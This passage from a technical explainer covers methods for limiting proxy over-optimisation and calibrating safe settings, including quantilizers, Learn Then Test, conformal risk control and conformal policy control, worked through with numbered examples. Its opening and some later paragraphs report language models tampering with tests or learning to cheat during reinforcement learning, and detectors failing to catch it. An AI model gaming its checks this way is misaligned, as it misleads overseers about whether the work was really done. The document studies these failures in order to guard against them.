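The models went back to tampering because they got so little reward for solving the problems without it. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them without tampering. When they limited how many correct solutions could count towards learning, tampering returned sooner. So the curve's shape depends on task difficulty as well as on the proxy and the model.

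### No clear trend

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, comparing them with plain imitation (q = 1) and with an agent trained to maximise the proxy. The paper's methods give values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

| Game | Proxy | True goal | Recorded games | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 | q = 0.01 much better; larger q about the same |
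| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the proxy-maximising agent in all three games, so some restraint clearly helped. But the strictest setting did better than the quantilizers in two games, and the loosest quantilizer did best in the third. In Video Pinball, the only one of the three games where quantilizers have a theoretical guarantee, even the proxy score followed no clear trend with q. In the other two, it rose steadily as q shrank.

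The amount of data may explain part of this. The top 1 per cent of 3,835 recorded games is 38 games, but the top 1 per cent of 380 is only about four, which is very little to learn from. If so, a quantilizer with a small q could do badly in Video Pinball for reasons unrelated to gaming the proxy. The proxy-maximising agent is also not the least cautious point on the same curve, because it learned by trial and error and could do things that no recorded player had done, while even the least cautious quantilizer imitates recorded games. Four settings and five runs are too few to tell a flat curve from a bumpy one.

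### Three checks

**The tail of the proxy error.** The designer collects answers known to be bad and counts how many have proxy scores above each level. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bad answers score above 2, ten score above 4 and one scores above 6. Each two-point step cuts the count by the same factor of ten, as in an exponential tail. If the counts were 100, 50 and 33, the tail would look heavy. The tail can differ between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates it separately for each one. If the designer has true scores, she can also check directly whether the answers with the highest proxy scores are worse than average, as Gui and colleagues do.

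The check can't detect events too rare to appear in the sample. Gui and colleagues prove that if two worlds differ only in the top 0.1 per cent of answers, best-of-10 results differ by at most 1 per cent of the full range of quality, while best-of-1,000 results could differ by as much as 63 per cent. A rising curve is therefore weak evidence about what happens when n exceeds the number of answers tested. A light tail can also be misleading if the errors are largest for bad answers. In one such simulation by Gui and colleagues, best-of-n results eventually got worse as n grew, although the proxy's ranking accuracy was 83 per cent.

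**Jumps between neighbouring settings.** The designer measures true performance at closely spaced settings, using the same test cases each time, and adds more settings wherever the result changes sharply. If the commuter tries her app only at five minutes and at fifteen, she sees steady improvement and misses the school run at ten. Finer spacing would reveal it, but no spacing can rule out a sharp drop narrower than the gaps. Small samples also produce false jumps. With 100 test cases and a success rate near one half, the measured rate at each setting is typically off by about five percentage points. Equal steps in KL divergence are also not equal steps in behaviour, as the legal model's fall from 42 correct answers to 28 showed.

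**A change in capability since the curve was measured calls for a new curve.** Besides network size, Pan and colleagues count longer training, finer control over actions and better sensors as capability, and each of these three reduced true reward in some of their tests. A change in training data can matter as much. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The others did so within 100 steps once their earlier training had included some examples of cheating, and in two of them the cheating rate peaked between 80 and 90 per cent. Replacing the proxy also calls for a new curve. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that a weak type of proxy led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update.

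The designer may not know which changes will affect the curve. Gao and colleagues found that models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a larger model doesn't always move the peak. Early warning signs are also unreliable. In the coding tasks studied in *SimHack* (2026), models that cheated more at the start did not necessarily start cheating habitually sooner. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad behaviour by measuring how far an agent's actions differed from a trusted policy's, but on at least one task each detector did either little better than guessing or worse than guessing. Most of the 2026 experiments described above used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so a designer working with a much larger model has to measure that model's curve.

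## Calibrating on held-out data when risk is not monotone

A designer who can measure the true loss at every setting doesn't have to guess the shape of the curve. She runs each setting on the same held-out examples and looks for those whose risk is within her tolerance. Her main problem is that a bad setting can test well by luck. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that ordinary tuning, such as trying a grid of values and keeping the best, gives no guarantee about the setting it returns.

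This kind of calibration suits settings the designer can change without retraining, such as a confidence threshold below which the system withholds an answer. The designer can then compute the losses at every threshold from one batch of outputs. If the setting were a penalty used in training, testing a hundred values would require training a hundred models.

Four procedures deal with luck differently, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A system has 100 levels of looseness, with level 1 the strictest. Every loss lies between 0 and 1, the designer has 1,000 calibration examples, and her tolerance α is 0.10. The system gets more useful as the level rises, so she wants the loosest safe level.

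| Level | 1 to 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured risk | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.030 | 0.055 | 0.150 |

The measured risk changes evenly between the levels shown. It is above the tolerance at levels 36 to 42, where performance dips. The standard rule would pick level 64, the loosest level that passes its test, but the rule's guarantee holds only if the risk is monotone.

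### Learn Then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns the choice into a series of statistical tests. For each setting, the designer first assumes that it is unsafe, meaning its true risk is above α. She then computes a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of measuring a risk this low if the assumption were true. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is safe.

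The simplest p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent losses between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true value. If the measured risk R is below α, then

p = exp(−2n(α − R)²)

and otherwise p is 1. At level 20 this gives exp(−2 × 1,000 × 0.05²), or about 0.007. At level 30 it gives 0.45, so a measured risk of 0.080 is weak evidence that the true risk is below 0.10.

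The designer also chooses an error probability δ, the maximum acceptable probability of approving any unsafe setting. With δ = 0.05, a single setting passes if its measured risk is at most about 0.061. But she is testing a hundred settings, and if many of them are unsafe, a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one could let several through.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of settings. Each p-value must then be at most 0.0005, which keeps the chance of accepting any unsafe setting to at most 0.05, even if all hundred are unsafe. To pass, a setting's measured risk must be at most about 0.038. In the example, levels 1 to 16 and 50 to 53 pass. The correction requires much stronger evidence at each level, but the designer can accept the safe region beyond the dip.

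The other remedy is to test the settings in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, which makes a correction unnecessary. The procedure can approve an unsafe setting only if the first truly unsafe setting in the order passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ. If that setting fails, testing stops, so no later setting can pass by luck. The limit on measured risk therefore stays at 0.061 however many settings there are.

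The natural order is to test the strictest levels first. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) describes this for a recommender system. The designer starts with recommendation lists short enough to be certain to fall within the tolerance, then lengthens them until a p-value exceeds δ. In the example, levels 1 to 23 pass and level 24 fails, so testing stops before reaching the good levels around 50.

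A compromise is to start testing from several levels. With 20 starting points, one at every fifth level, each sequence of tests uses a twentieth of δ and moves towards looser levels until a test fails. The limit on measured risk is then about 0.045. The sequence that starts at level 50 reaches level 56, three levels further than Bonferroni allows. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend this variant when neighbouring settings behave alike but the designer doesn't know where the good region lies. She has to fix the order and the starting points before she looks at the calibration data. If she doesn't know what order to use, she can set aside part of the data to learn one.

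With probability at least 1 − δ, all the accepted settings simultaneously have a true risk of at most α. The designer can therefore choose any of them, and can even use the same data to find the most useful one.

In return, she has to leave a wide margin below her tolerance. Part of that margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the most variable losses possible. If every loss is either 0 or 1, exact binomial probabilities raise the limits from 0.061 to about 0.084 in fixed order, and from 0.038 to about 0.069 with the Bonferroni correction. Angelopoulos and colleagues use exact binomial probabilities for a classifier that can decline to answer. In another of their experiments, on recognising unfamiliar images, a more elaborate version of the method broke its risk limits in 10 per cent of random splits, about the most that the chosen δ of 10 per cent allows.

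Even the strict end may fail the test. A trusted policy with a true risk of 0.08 is within the tolerance, but 1,000 examples will usually give a measured risk near 0.08, above the Hoeffding limit of 0.061. Testing in fixed order would then stop at once and approve nothing. At a measured risk of 0.08, the designer would need about 3,750 examples to approve the trusted policy. Learn Then Test is the only one of the four procedures that does not assume the strict end is safe, and it may return no setting.

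### Lowering the target

Aldirawi and colleagues keep the standard rule and run it with a lower tolerance. For m settings, n independent calibration examples and losses between 0 and 1, they show that the standard rule's expected loss is at most α + D(m, n), where

D(m, n) = √(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m)))

The logarithm is natural. D is an upper limit on the error that searching among the settings can add. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all m settings together, bounds the average largest gap between measured and true risk.

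The designer runs the standard rule at α − D instead of at her tolerance, α. Her expected loss is then at most α, provided the true risk at the strict end is at most α − D. Single cases at the strict end can still have large losses, because this condition limits only their average.

| Calibration examples | D for 100 settings | D for 200 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0563 | 0.0593 |
| 10,000 | 0.0178 | 0.0188 |
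| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0059 |

Doubling the number of settings increases D only slightly, while a tenfold increase in data cuts it to about a third. In the example, D is 0.0563, which lowers the target from the tolerance of 0.10 to 0.0437. The rule picks level 55, which has a measured risk of 0.0425. It can skip the dip because it selects the loosest setting that passes, wherever that setting lies. With fewer than about 320 examples, D would exceed the tolerance and no setting could pass.

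One might hope that a cleverer proof would shrink D. Aldirawi and colleagues rule out any large improvement for the standard rule. For any tolerance, and once n is large enough, they construct a case that meets all their assumptions and in which the rule's expected loss is at least

α + c × min(1, √(log m / n))

Here c is a positive constant that depends only on α. The excess therefore has the same order as D, and without further assumptions no analysis of this rule can improve on D by more than a constant factor. The result does not rule out a different selection rule that needs a smaller correction.

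Assuming smoothness also helps. If no single loss changes faster than a known rate as the setting moves, the gap between measured and true risk can't differ much between neighbouring settings, and the correction stops growing with the number of settings. If the steepest permitted slope would take a loss from 0 to 1 over the whole range of settings, 10,000 examples give a correction of about 0.022, however fine the grid.

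The method was more cautious than necessary in the paper's tests. On artificial data with a tolerance of 0.15, the standard rule exceeded the tolerance in about 10.5 per cent of 400 repetitions. With the lowered target, risk averaged 0.128 and never exceeded the tolerance. On object detection, with 2,500 calibration images, 200 settings and a tolerance of 0.33, the lowered target reduced the share of random splits above the tolerance from about 48 per cent to about 1 per cent. However, the average list of detected objects grew from 5.1 to 8.7.

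The theorem probably doesn't cover that second success. D is about 0.038 for these numbers, so the theorem requires a true risk of at most about 0.292 at the strict end, well below the 0.32 measured there. The theorem often won't apply when a designer's trusted policy only just meets the standard.

### Stability

D guards against the worst possible curve, but many real curves are much better behaved. Angelopoulos asks how much the choice of setting depends on any single example. Adding the next case to the n calibration cases gives n + 1 cases, and the loss can be averaged over them in two ways. The first average uses a single setting chosen from all n + 1 cases. The second measures the loss on each case at a setting chosen from the other n. The *stability gap* is the second average minus the first. If choosing the setting from all n + 1 cases gives an expected loss of at most α minus this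 gap, then choosing it from the calibration data alone gives an expected loss of at most α.

The gap is large when the risk comes close to α in two distant regions. Suppose there are eleven cases in all, α is 0.2, and only two levels matter. Three of the cases have a loss of 1 at level 90, and none has a loss at level 20. The rule picks the loosest level whose average measured loss is at most α, without the standard rule's extra allowance for the next case.

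When the rule uses all eleven cases, level 90 has a risk of 3/11, or 0.27, so the rule picks level 20 and no case has a loss. If one of the three cases that level 90 harms is left out, the other ten contain only two losses. Level 90 then passes with a risk of exactly 0.2, and the rule picks it, which harms the case left out. If one of the other eight cases is left out, level 90 has a risk of 0.3 and the rule stays at level 20. Three of the eleven cases therefore have a loss of 1 when they are left out, so the expected loss is 0.27 instead of 0.

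The distance between the two levels is what does the damage. If removing a case only moved the choice from level 20 to level 21, and losses changed smoothly, the case left out would fare almost the same at either level. Angelopoulos proves a bound for this favourable situation. The risk has to cross α with a clear slope at the chosen setting, and must stay well above α at all looser settings. The expected loss is then at most

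α + L/(k(n + 1))

where L is the fastest rate at which any single loss can change with the setting and k is the slope of the risk at the crossing. With L = 1, k = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the excess is about 0.002. The grid correction D was 0.056 for the same amount of data, so smoothness can be worth a great deal. Without it, Angelopoulos also gives a bound for arbitrary losses on a grid, but with 1,000 examples and 101 settings its excess is about 0.075, somewhat worse than D.

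In the running example, the loosest crossing lies between levels 64 and 65. Removing one example changes a measured risk by at most about 0.001, which moves the crossing by about a tenth of a level. If the gap were 0.002, the designer would run the rule at 0.098 and still get level 64. But if the measured risk at level 90 had been 0.1005 instead of 0.150, removing one bad case could have moved her choice from 64 to 90.

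A designer rarely knows L and k, so Angelopoulos estimates the gap from the calibration data using the bootstrap, which draws many datasets at random from the real one, with repeats allowed, and calculates the gap in each. For an image classifier that could decline to answer, calibrated on 1,000 examples, the estimated gap was 0.006. The correction raised accuracy from slightly below the 90 per cent target to slightly above it. For a system that outlined gut polyps, calibrated on 500 examples, the estimated gap was about 0.00007 and the correction made no visible difference. Learn Then Test was more cautious than either version of the rule in both experiments.

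Nobody has proved that the bootstrap estimate is reliable here, and Angelopoulos lists a proof as future work. On Aldirawi and colleagues' object-detection task, the bootstrap correction only reduced the share of splits that exceeded the tolerance from 48 per cent to about 45 per cent. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the average risk is within the tolerance, but a designer who wants a margin of safety won't get one from a small estimated gap.

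### Requiring every stricter setting to pass

Prinster and colleagues' generalised conformal risk control reverses the standard rule's search. It starts at the strict end, applies the standard rule's test to each setting in turn, and chooses the last setting before the first failure, so that setting and all stricter ones pass. When the risk is monotone, this gives the same answer as the standard rule.

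In the example, level 34 passes and level 35 fails, so the procedure picks level 34. Learn Then Test in fixed order also stops at the dip, but earlier, at level 23, because it requires stronger evidence at each step. Neither procedure can reach the standard rule's level 64.

Stopping at the first failure prevents jumps over a dip but doesn't restore the guarantee by itself. Prinster and colleagues show this with three equally likely cases and four settings. The tolerance is 0.10, and the losses are as follows.

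| Setting | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly loose | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Looser | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Loosest | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Two of the three cases serve as calibration data, and the third comes next. The largest possible loss is 0.15, so a setting passes if the average of the two calibration losses and 0.15 is at most 0.10, which means the two losses add up to at most 0.15. If Case C comes next, the slightly loose setting passes and the looser one fails, so the procedure stops at the slightly loose setting. If Case B comes next, the procedure stops at the looser setting. If Case A comes next, every setting passes, so the procedure stops at the loosest. Whichever case comes next, it loses 0.15, so the expected loss is one and a half times the tolerance.

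The trouble is again that a single case can move the choice to the setting that suits it worst. Prinster and colleagues therefore add two quantities to the bound. K is the fastest rate at which any single loss can change with the setting, and ε is how far the chosen setting moves, on average, when one calibration example is replaced. If no case at the strict end ever has a loss above α, then

expected loss ≤ α + Kε

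Suppose the settings run from 0 to 1, a loss can change by at most 2 over that range, and replacing an example moves the choice by 0.005 on average. With a tolerance of 0.10, the expected loss is then at most 0.11. If the designer knows K, she can bring this bound back to 0.10 by lowering the target in advance to allow for how far the choice would move if an example had the smallest or largest possible loss.

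K depends on the world as well as the system, so the designer may be unable to check it. In the same paper, Prinster and colleagues propose conformal policy control, which avoids this problem by using a likelihood-ratio cap to build the smoothness into the policy itself.

A test of generalised conformal risk control on medical question answering used four collections of health questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had written the answers, GPT-4o had split them into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had marked each claim true or false against a reference answer. The system dropped every claim whose confidence score fell below a threshold, so a higher threshold was stricter. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, or zero if none remained.

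The share of an answer's claims that are false isn't monotone in the threshold. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, the share is a quarter. A stricter threshold that drops one of the true claims raises it to a third.

Prinster and colleagues tested 200 thresholds and 20 tolerances between 0.005 and 0.10, using 70 per cent of the data for calibration and averaging the results over 25 random splits. The share of false claims stayed at or below the tolerance at every tolerance tested. With their method, the system also kept at least as many true claims as with either of two other methods, and often many more. One was Learn Then Test. The other replaced each case's loss with its highest value at any setting at least as strict, which makes the loss monotone, and then applied the standard rule.

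The second method's full guarantee doesn't require smoothness, but the method counts bumps in individual cases' losses that would cancel out in the average. If half the cases have a loss of 0.2 at one setting only and the other half have it at a different setting only, the average risk never exceeds 0.1. Taking each case's worst value before averaging can raise the estimate to 0.2. In Aldirawi and colleagues' object-detection test, this method produced lists averaging 12.6 objects, compared with 8.7 for the lowered target.

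The medical result is good evidence that the search works on a realistic curve, but the bound α + Kε explains little of that result. The false share jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold, so K is very large and the bound is too loose to be useful. Learn Then Test also had a harder task in the comparison, because its guarantee covers more than a good average. GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels were used as the ground truth, so a false claim that it labeled true counted as a success.

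### Average and high-probability guarantees

Lowering the target, relying on stability and using generalised conformal risk control all limit the average loss over many repetitions of the whole process, including the draw of the calibration data. Learn Then Test instead limits the probability that a particular calibration produces a setting whose risk exceeds the target. The difference may matter to a designer who calibrates and deploys only once.

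An average risk of 0.10 is compatible with a true risk of 0.20 for half of the calibration samples and zero for the other half. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that, for a language model that can decline to answer, a guarantee on the average does not ensure that every calibration sample gives a threshold within the tolerance. In the object-detection test, 48 per cent of splits exceeded the tolerance even though the average stayed close to the target. Some of that spread came from the limited number of test images, since even a safe setting can exceed the tolerance on a bad test sample.

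A high-probability guarantee can hold while the average risk exceeds α. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee does not limit the risk in up to 5 per cent of calibrations. If the risk were 1 in those and 0.10 in the rest, the average would be 0.145. Neither a high-probability guarantee nor a guarantee on the average implies the other at the same tolerance.

An average guarantee makes sense for an organisation that calibrates many systems separately and bears the total loss, because good and bad calibration samples offset each other. For a single system that would be hard to withdraw, the high-probability guarantee is usually worth its wider margin. Both guarantees average over cases, so a medical system can meet either one and still do badly on a rare disease unless the designer calibrates for that disease separately.

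### Shifted data and rare catastrophes

All four procedures assume that future cases resemble the calibration data. If they don't, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on the size of the change. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* bounds the extra risk by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new populations. With a tolerance of 0.10 and a distance of 0.05, the expected risk could be as high as 0.15. The designer seldom knows this distance in advance.

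In experiments, ordinary shifts between calibration and test data were enough to cause failures. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calibrated the standard rule once, then tested it on data from later in a simulated time sequence. The risk exceeded the target in 15 of 25 configurations. When the calibration and test data came from different datasets, the risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs.

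A high-probability guarantee does not protect against this. In *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), Learn Then Test failed at a tolerance of 20 per cent in all ten runs on medical questions that arrived in sorted instead of random order. On school mathematics, with a tolerance of 5 per cent, the standard rule failed in all ten runs under each of two reorderings, with risks of 5.4 and 14.6 per cent.

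If the designer knows how the population has changed, she can give more weight to calibration examples that have become more common. Aldirawi and colleagues extend their bound to this case, but the main correction, D, grows in proportion to the largest weight. If some cases have become five times as common, D rises from 0.056 to 0.28 in the running example, and she needs 25 times as much data to bring it back to 0.056. Aldirawi and colleagues also assume that she knows the weights exactly.

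A rare catastrophe is harder to deal with because it may not appear in the data. If it occurs once in 10,000 cases, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The guarantee may still hold, but for a loss that doesn't reflect how bad a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the same as an ordinary error, it adds only 0.0001 to the risk and has no noticeable effect on the choice of setting.

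The designer could instead treat catastrophes as a separate risk with a much lower tolerance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a single setting causes them in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, she needs about 30,000 examples with no catastrophes. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 settings, she needs about 76,000. Lowering the target would take more than 300 million examples, because D shrinks only with the square root of n. The bootstrap can't help, because it only resamples the cases she already has and can't add a catastrophe that is missing from them.

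Starting from the strictest settings keeps the designer closer to behaviour that people have already tried, which may reduce the danger if catastrophes are more common at looser settings. The designer has to judge whether they are, because calibration data without a catastrophe can't confirm it.

### Which procedure to use

The levels in this table come from the running example, with 1,000 calibration examples and a tolerance of 0.10. Learn Then Test uses Hoeffding p-values and an error probability of 0.05.

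| Procedure | Level chosen | When to use it | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn Then Test, fixed order | 23 | One deployment that must not go wrong, with the safe settings probably next to the strict end | High probability | Stops at the first dip |
| Learn Then Test, Bonferroni | 53 | The same, but a good region may lie beyond a dip | High probability | Needs strong evidence at every setting |
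| Learn Then Test, 20 starts | 56 | The same, when neighbouring settings behave alike | High probability | Can miss a good region that lies between starting points |
| Lowered target | 55 | Thousands of examples, no knowledge of the curve's shape, and a strict end well within the tolerance | Average | Useless with little data |
| Stability | 64, if the gap is 0.002 | Smooth losses and one clear crossing of the tolerance | Average | The bootstrap estimate of the gap has no proof behind it |
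| Generalised conformal risk control | 34 | Smooth losses, and a preference for staying on the strict side of any dip | Average, with an excess of up to Kε | K is often unknown or very large |

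## Choosing from the records of a trusted policy

A hospital can't measure the harm of an untested treatment policy without treating patients under it. Often the only data are records of the treatments given under the trusted policy and their outcomes. These records can still help the designer judge a looser policy, provided the trusted policy occasionally chose the treatments that the looser policy would choose often.

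A second commuter varies her route. Each morning she picks one of three roads at random, with fixed probabilities, and she has kept a record of 1,000 trips. Her app has an optimised policy that would mostly send her by motorway.

| Route | Her share | Trips | Late arrivals | App's share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual road | 80% | 800 | 32 | 8% | 0.1 |
| School road | 15% | 150 | 45 | 12% | 0.8 |
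| Motorway | 5% | 50 | 1 | 80% | 16 |

### Importance weighting

The last column divides the app's share by hers. *Importance weighting* multiplies each recorded loss by this ratio, so outcomes count for more if the new policy would make them more common. Her 78 late arrivals are reweighted to 32 × 0.1 + 45 × 0.8 + 1 × 16 = 55.2. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives an estimated late rate of 5.5 per cent under the app's policy, compared with 7.8 per cent under her own.

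She doesn't need a theory of traffic for this calculation, because the roads are the same under both policies. Only the share of trips on each road differs, and she knows those shares exactly. But traffic on each road has to keep behaving as it did, and the records have to include whatever influenced her choices. If she had taken the motorway only on public holidays, its good record would be a poor guide to a working Monday.

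The estimate is also fragile. The 50 motorway trips account for 800 of the 1,000 units of weight, so one more late arrival among them would raise the estimate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for one more on the usual road. Estimates for looser policies tend to depend more on a few heavily weighted records.

Long sequences of actions make this much worse, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If a new policy is twice as likely as the trusted one to take each of ten recorded actions, that sequence gets a weight of 1,024.

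### Why the loosest policy that looks safe is a biased choice

Importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate of risk for a policy chosen in advance. If a designer instead estimates the risk of every candidate and picks the loosest one whose estimate is below her tolerance, the estimate for that policy is no longer unbiased, because she is more likely to pick a candidate whose estimated risk happens to be too low. Prinster and colleagues connect this with the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the option with the best estimate to disappoint.

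As with held-out calibration data, a bad candidate can look safe by luck, and importance weighting makes this worse. The loosest policies usually have the noisiest estimates, and they are also the ones the designer would most like to approve.

### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues designed conformal policy control for this situation. It needs a trusted policy whose true risk is within the tolerance, an optimised policy trained in any way, and the probability that each policy gives to each action. The conservatism setting is the cap β on the likelihood ratio between the two policies, and a larger cap is looser. With records from the trusted policy alone, the procedure has five steps:

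1. **Cap the ratio.** For each candidate β, cap the optimised policy's probabilities at β times the trusted policy's and rescale them.
2. **Reweight the records.** Divide each recorded action's probability under the capped policy by its probability under the trusted policy.
3. **Allow for the next case.** Add an imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the largest possible loss.
4. **Search from strict to loose.** Start at the strict end and stop at the first β whose estimated risk exceeds α. Keep the last β that passed.
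5. **Sample by rejection.** Draw actions from the optimised policy and accept or reject each one at random, so that the accepted actions follow the capped policy.

The test in the third and fourth steps is

(w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max × L_max) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ α

Here the w's are weights and the L's are losses. If every weight is 1, this is the standard rule's test. The direction of the search comes from generalised conformal risk control.

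The commuter's tolerance is a late rate of 0.15. Her app tries six caps:

| Cap β | Usual road | School road | Motorway | Largest weight | Estimated risk, with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.079 |
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 25% | 8.3% | 1.7 | 0.105 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 0.137 |
| 0.8 | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 3.3 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 10 | 0.117 |
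| 16 | 8% | 12% | 80% | 16 | 0.070 |

The search stops at 0.8 and returns 0.4. As the cap rises, the policy at first shifts trips from the usual road to both other roads, and the school road makes her late. The motorway takes over only at larger caps. The app's own policy has the lowest estimated risk in the table, much lower than the policy at 0.4, but the search never reaches it because it stops when performance dips.

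A designer who wants to do no worse than the trusted policy can't set the tolerance at that policy's measured risk. The commuter's own late rate is 0.078, and the allowance for the next trip raises her estimated risk to 0.079. With a tolerance of 0.078, even the strictest setting would fail, and the procedure would fall back on her existing habits.

To carry out the policy at β = 0.4, the app draws a route from its optimised policy. It always accepts the usual road, accepts the school road half the time and accepts the motorway 2.5 per cent of the time. It draws again after each rejection and needs 6.25 draws on average. Drawing from her own habits instead, and rejecting three quarters of the usual-road trips, gives the same policy in an average of 2.5 draws. Rejection sampling matters more for a system that writes long texts or designs molecules, because nobody could list all its possible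 outputs and rescale their probabilities. The designer can also change the tolerance later without retraining either policy.

### The guarantee and its smoothness condition

If losses lie between 0 and B, the theorem limits the average loss to

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here ε is the average distance the chosen cap moves when one record is replaced, as a fraction of the smaller of the two caps. With α = 0.15, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.167.

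Conformal policy control requires only the system's action probabilities to change smoothly with the setting, whereas generalised conformal risk control requires each case's loss to do so. This is because the setting changes how often the system takes each action, but not the loss from that action. For example, a late arrival by the school road is equally bad whether the app recommends the road often or rarely.

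The cap ensures that they do. Doubling β multiplies each action's capped probability, before rescaling, by a factor between one and two. The sum of those probabilities, which the rescaling divides by, grows by a factor in the same range. Any action's final probability can therefore at most double or halve. If losses are never negative, the average loss can't more than double either, and a 10 per cent increase in the cap can't raise it by more than 10 per cent. So long as the policy doesn't change which situations the system faces, the average loss can't have cliffs along this scale, whatever the world is like, though it can still have dips, as the commuter's table shows.

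The designer gets smoothness automatically, but the theorem's stability term, ε, depends on the data. If the dip at 0.8 had an estimated risk of 0.1501, replacing one late trip with a punctual one could move the search's stopping point from 0.4 to 16. A jump like that makes ε large and the bound useless.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Once the records come from several successive policies, the exact weights require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The theorem doesn't strictly cover either shortcut.

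### Experiments with conformal policy control

The experiments use more than the records of one trusted policy, because the system collects new data in each round and uses them in the next. The first round most closely matches the situation of a designer who has only old records.

In the active-learning experiment, a program chose which examples to add to its training data from three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. It preferred examples for which its predictions were most uncertain. Prinster and colleagues added an artificial rule that made unusual examples likely to be off limits, so this preference led the program towards violations. Conformal policy control kept the violation rate at the tolerance of 0.2 while prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without control.

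The sequence-design experiment used a test problem that imitates the search for useful biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, which scored well if they contained four hidden patterns. Some sequences were infeasible, just as some proteins are impossible to make. The trusted policy was a model trained on improvements found by a simple evolutionary search, and later models learned from the scores of earlier proposals. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80 per cent. Control let the designer set that share through the tolerance α. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

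These tolerances would be far too loose for medicine. Here an infeasible sequence wastes only one trial, so a system can produce many of them without serious harm. The experiment is good evidence that restraint can make up for any performance it sacrifices when violations are merely wasteful, but it doesn't show that a strict tolerance would sacrifice as little.

Another test compared the method with the usual practice of tuning by hand. A standard program for constrained search had a "temperature" setting that controlled how boldly it explored. At temperatures of 2, 1 and 0.1, the program broke the constraint more often than the tolerance of 0.4 allowed. Adding conformal policy control kept the violation rate well below 0.4 at all three temperatures, and the results were about as good or better. The test was small, because the objective was a two-dimensional mathematical function.

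### Earlier methods

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) deals with selection bias by testing only one policy for safety. The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to choose a promising candidate policy and the other four fifths to compute a lower bound on that policy's performance. If the bound is below the minimum, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

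When records are scarce, each candidate is a mixture of the initial policy and a new one, and the mixing weight controls how conservative the candidate is. At a weight of 0.5, an action that the initial policy takes 40 per cent of the time can have any probability from 20 to 70 per cent in the mixture. The algorithm picks the weight by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a policy to part of the search data and checks it on the rest. Picking the weight this way can't bias the safety test, because it doesn't use the test data.

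On Mountain Car, the algorithm with its most cautious bound could improve on the initial policy after 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with cross-validation. A version that used approximate bootstrap bounds and kept collecting data needed as few as 50. The researchers set δ at 5 per cent, but the algorithms wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases on Mountain Car, and in none on a grid world or an advertising task built from a large company's data. The bounds were therefore probably stricter than necessary.

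The error probability δ applies to each test separately. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's claim about repeated use. The chance of at least one error over k rounds could be as high as kδ, not 2δ. Ten rounds at 5 per cent each could therefore have up to a 50 per cent chance of at least one error.

Thomas and colleagues' guarantee holds with high probability, while conformal policy control limits the average loss. The algorithm from Thomas and colleagues also finds its own policy and then certifies or rejects it. Conformal policy control can take an unsafe policy that somebody else trained and restrain it until it meets the tolerance.

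*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies caution action by action. The new policy copies the trusted policy on actions that have too few records in a given situation, and can improve on it elsewhere. In the simplest version, "too few" means fewer than a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold is more cautious.

With a threshold of 100 trips, the second commuter would keep taking the motorway on 5 per cent of her trips, because she has driven it only 50 times. She would make all her other trips on the usual road, which has a better record than the school road. Her estimated late rate would fall from 7.8 to 3.9 per cent without her using the motorway more often. With a threshold of 50, she would always take the motorway, based on just those 50 trips.

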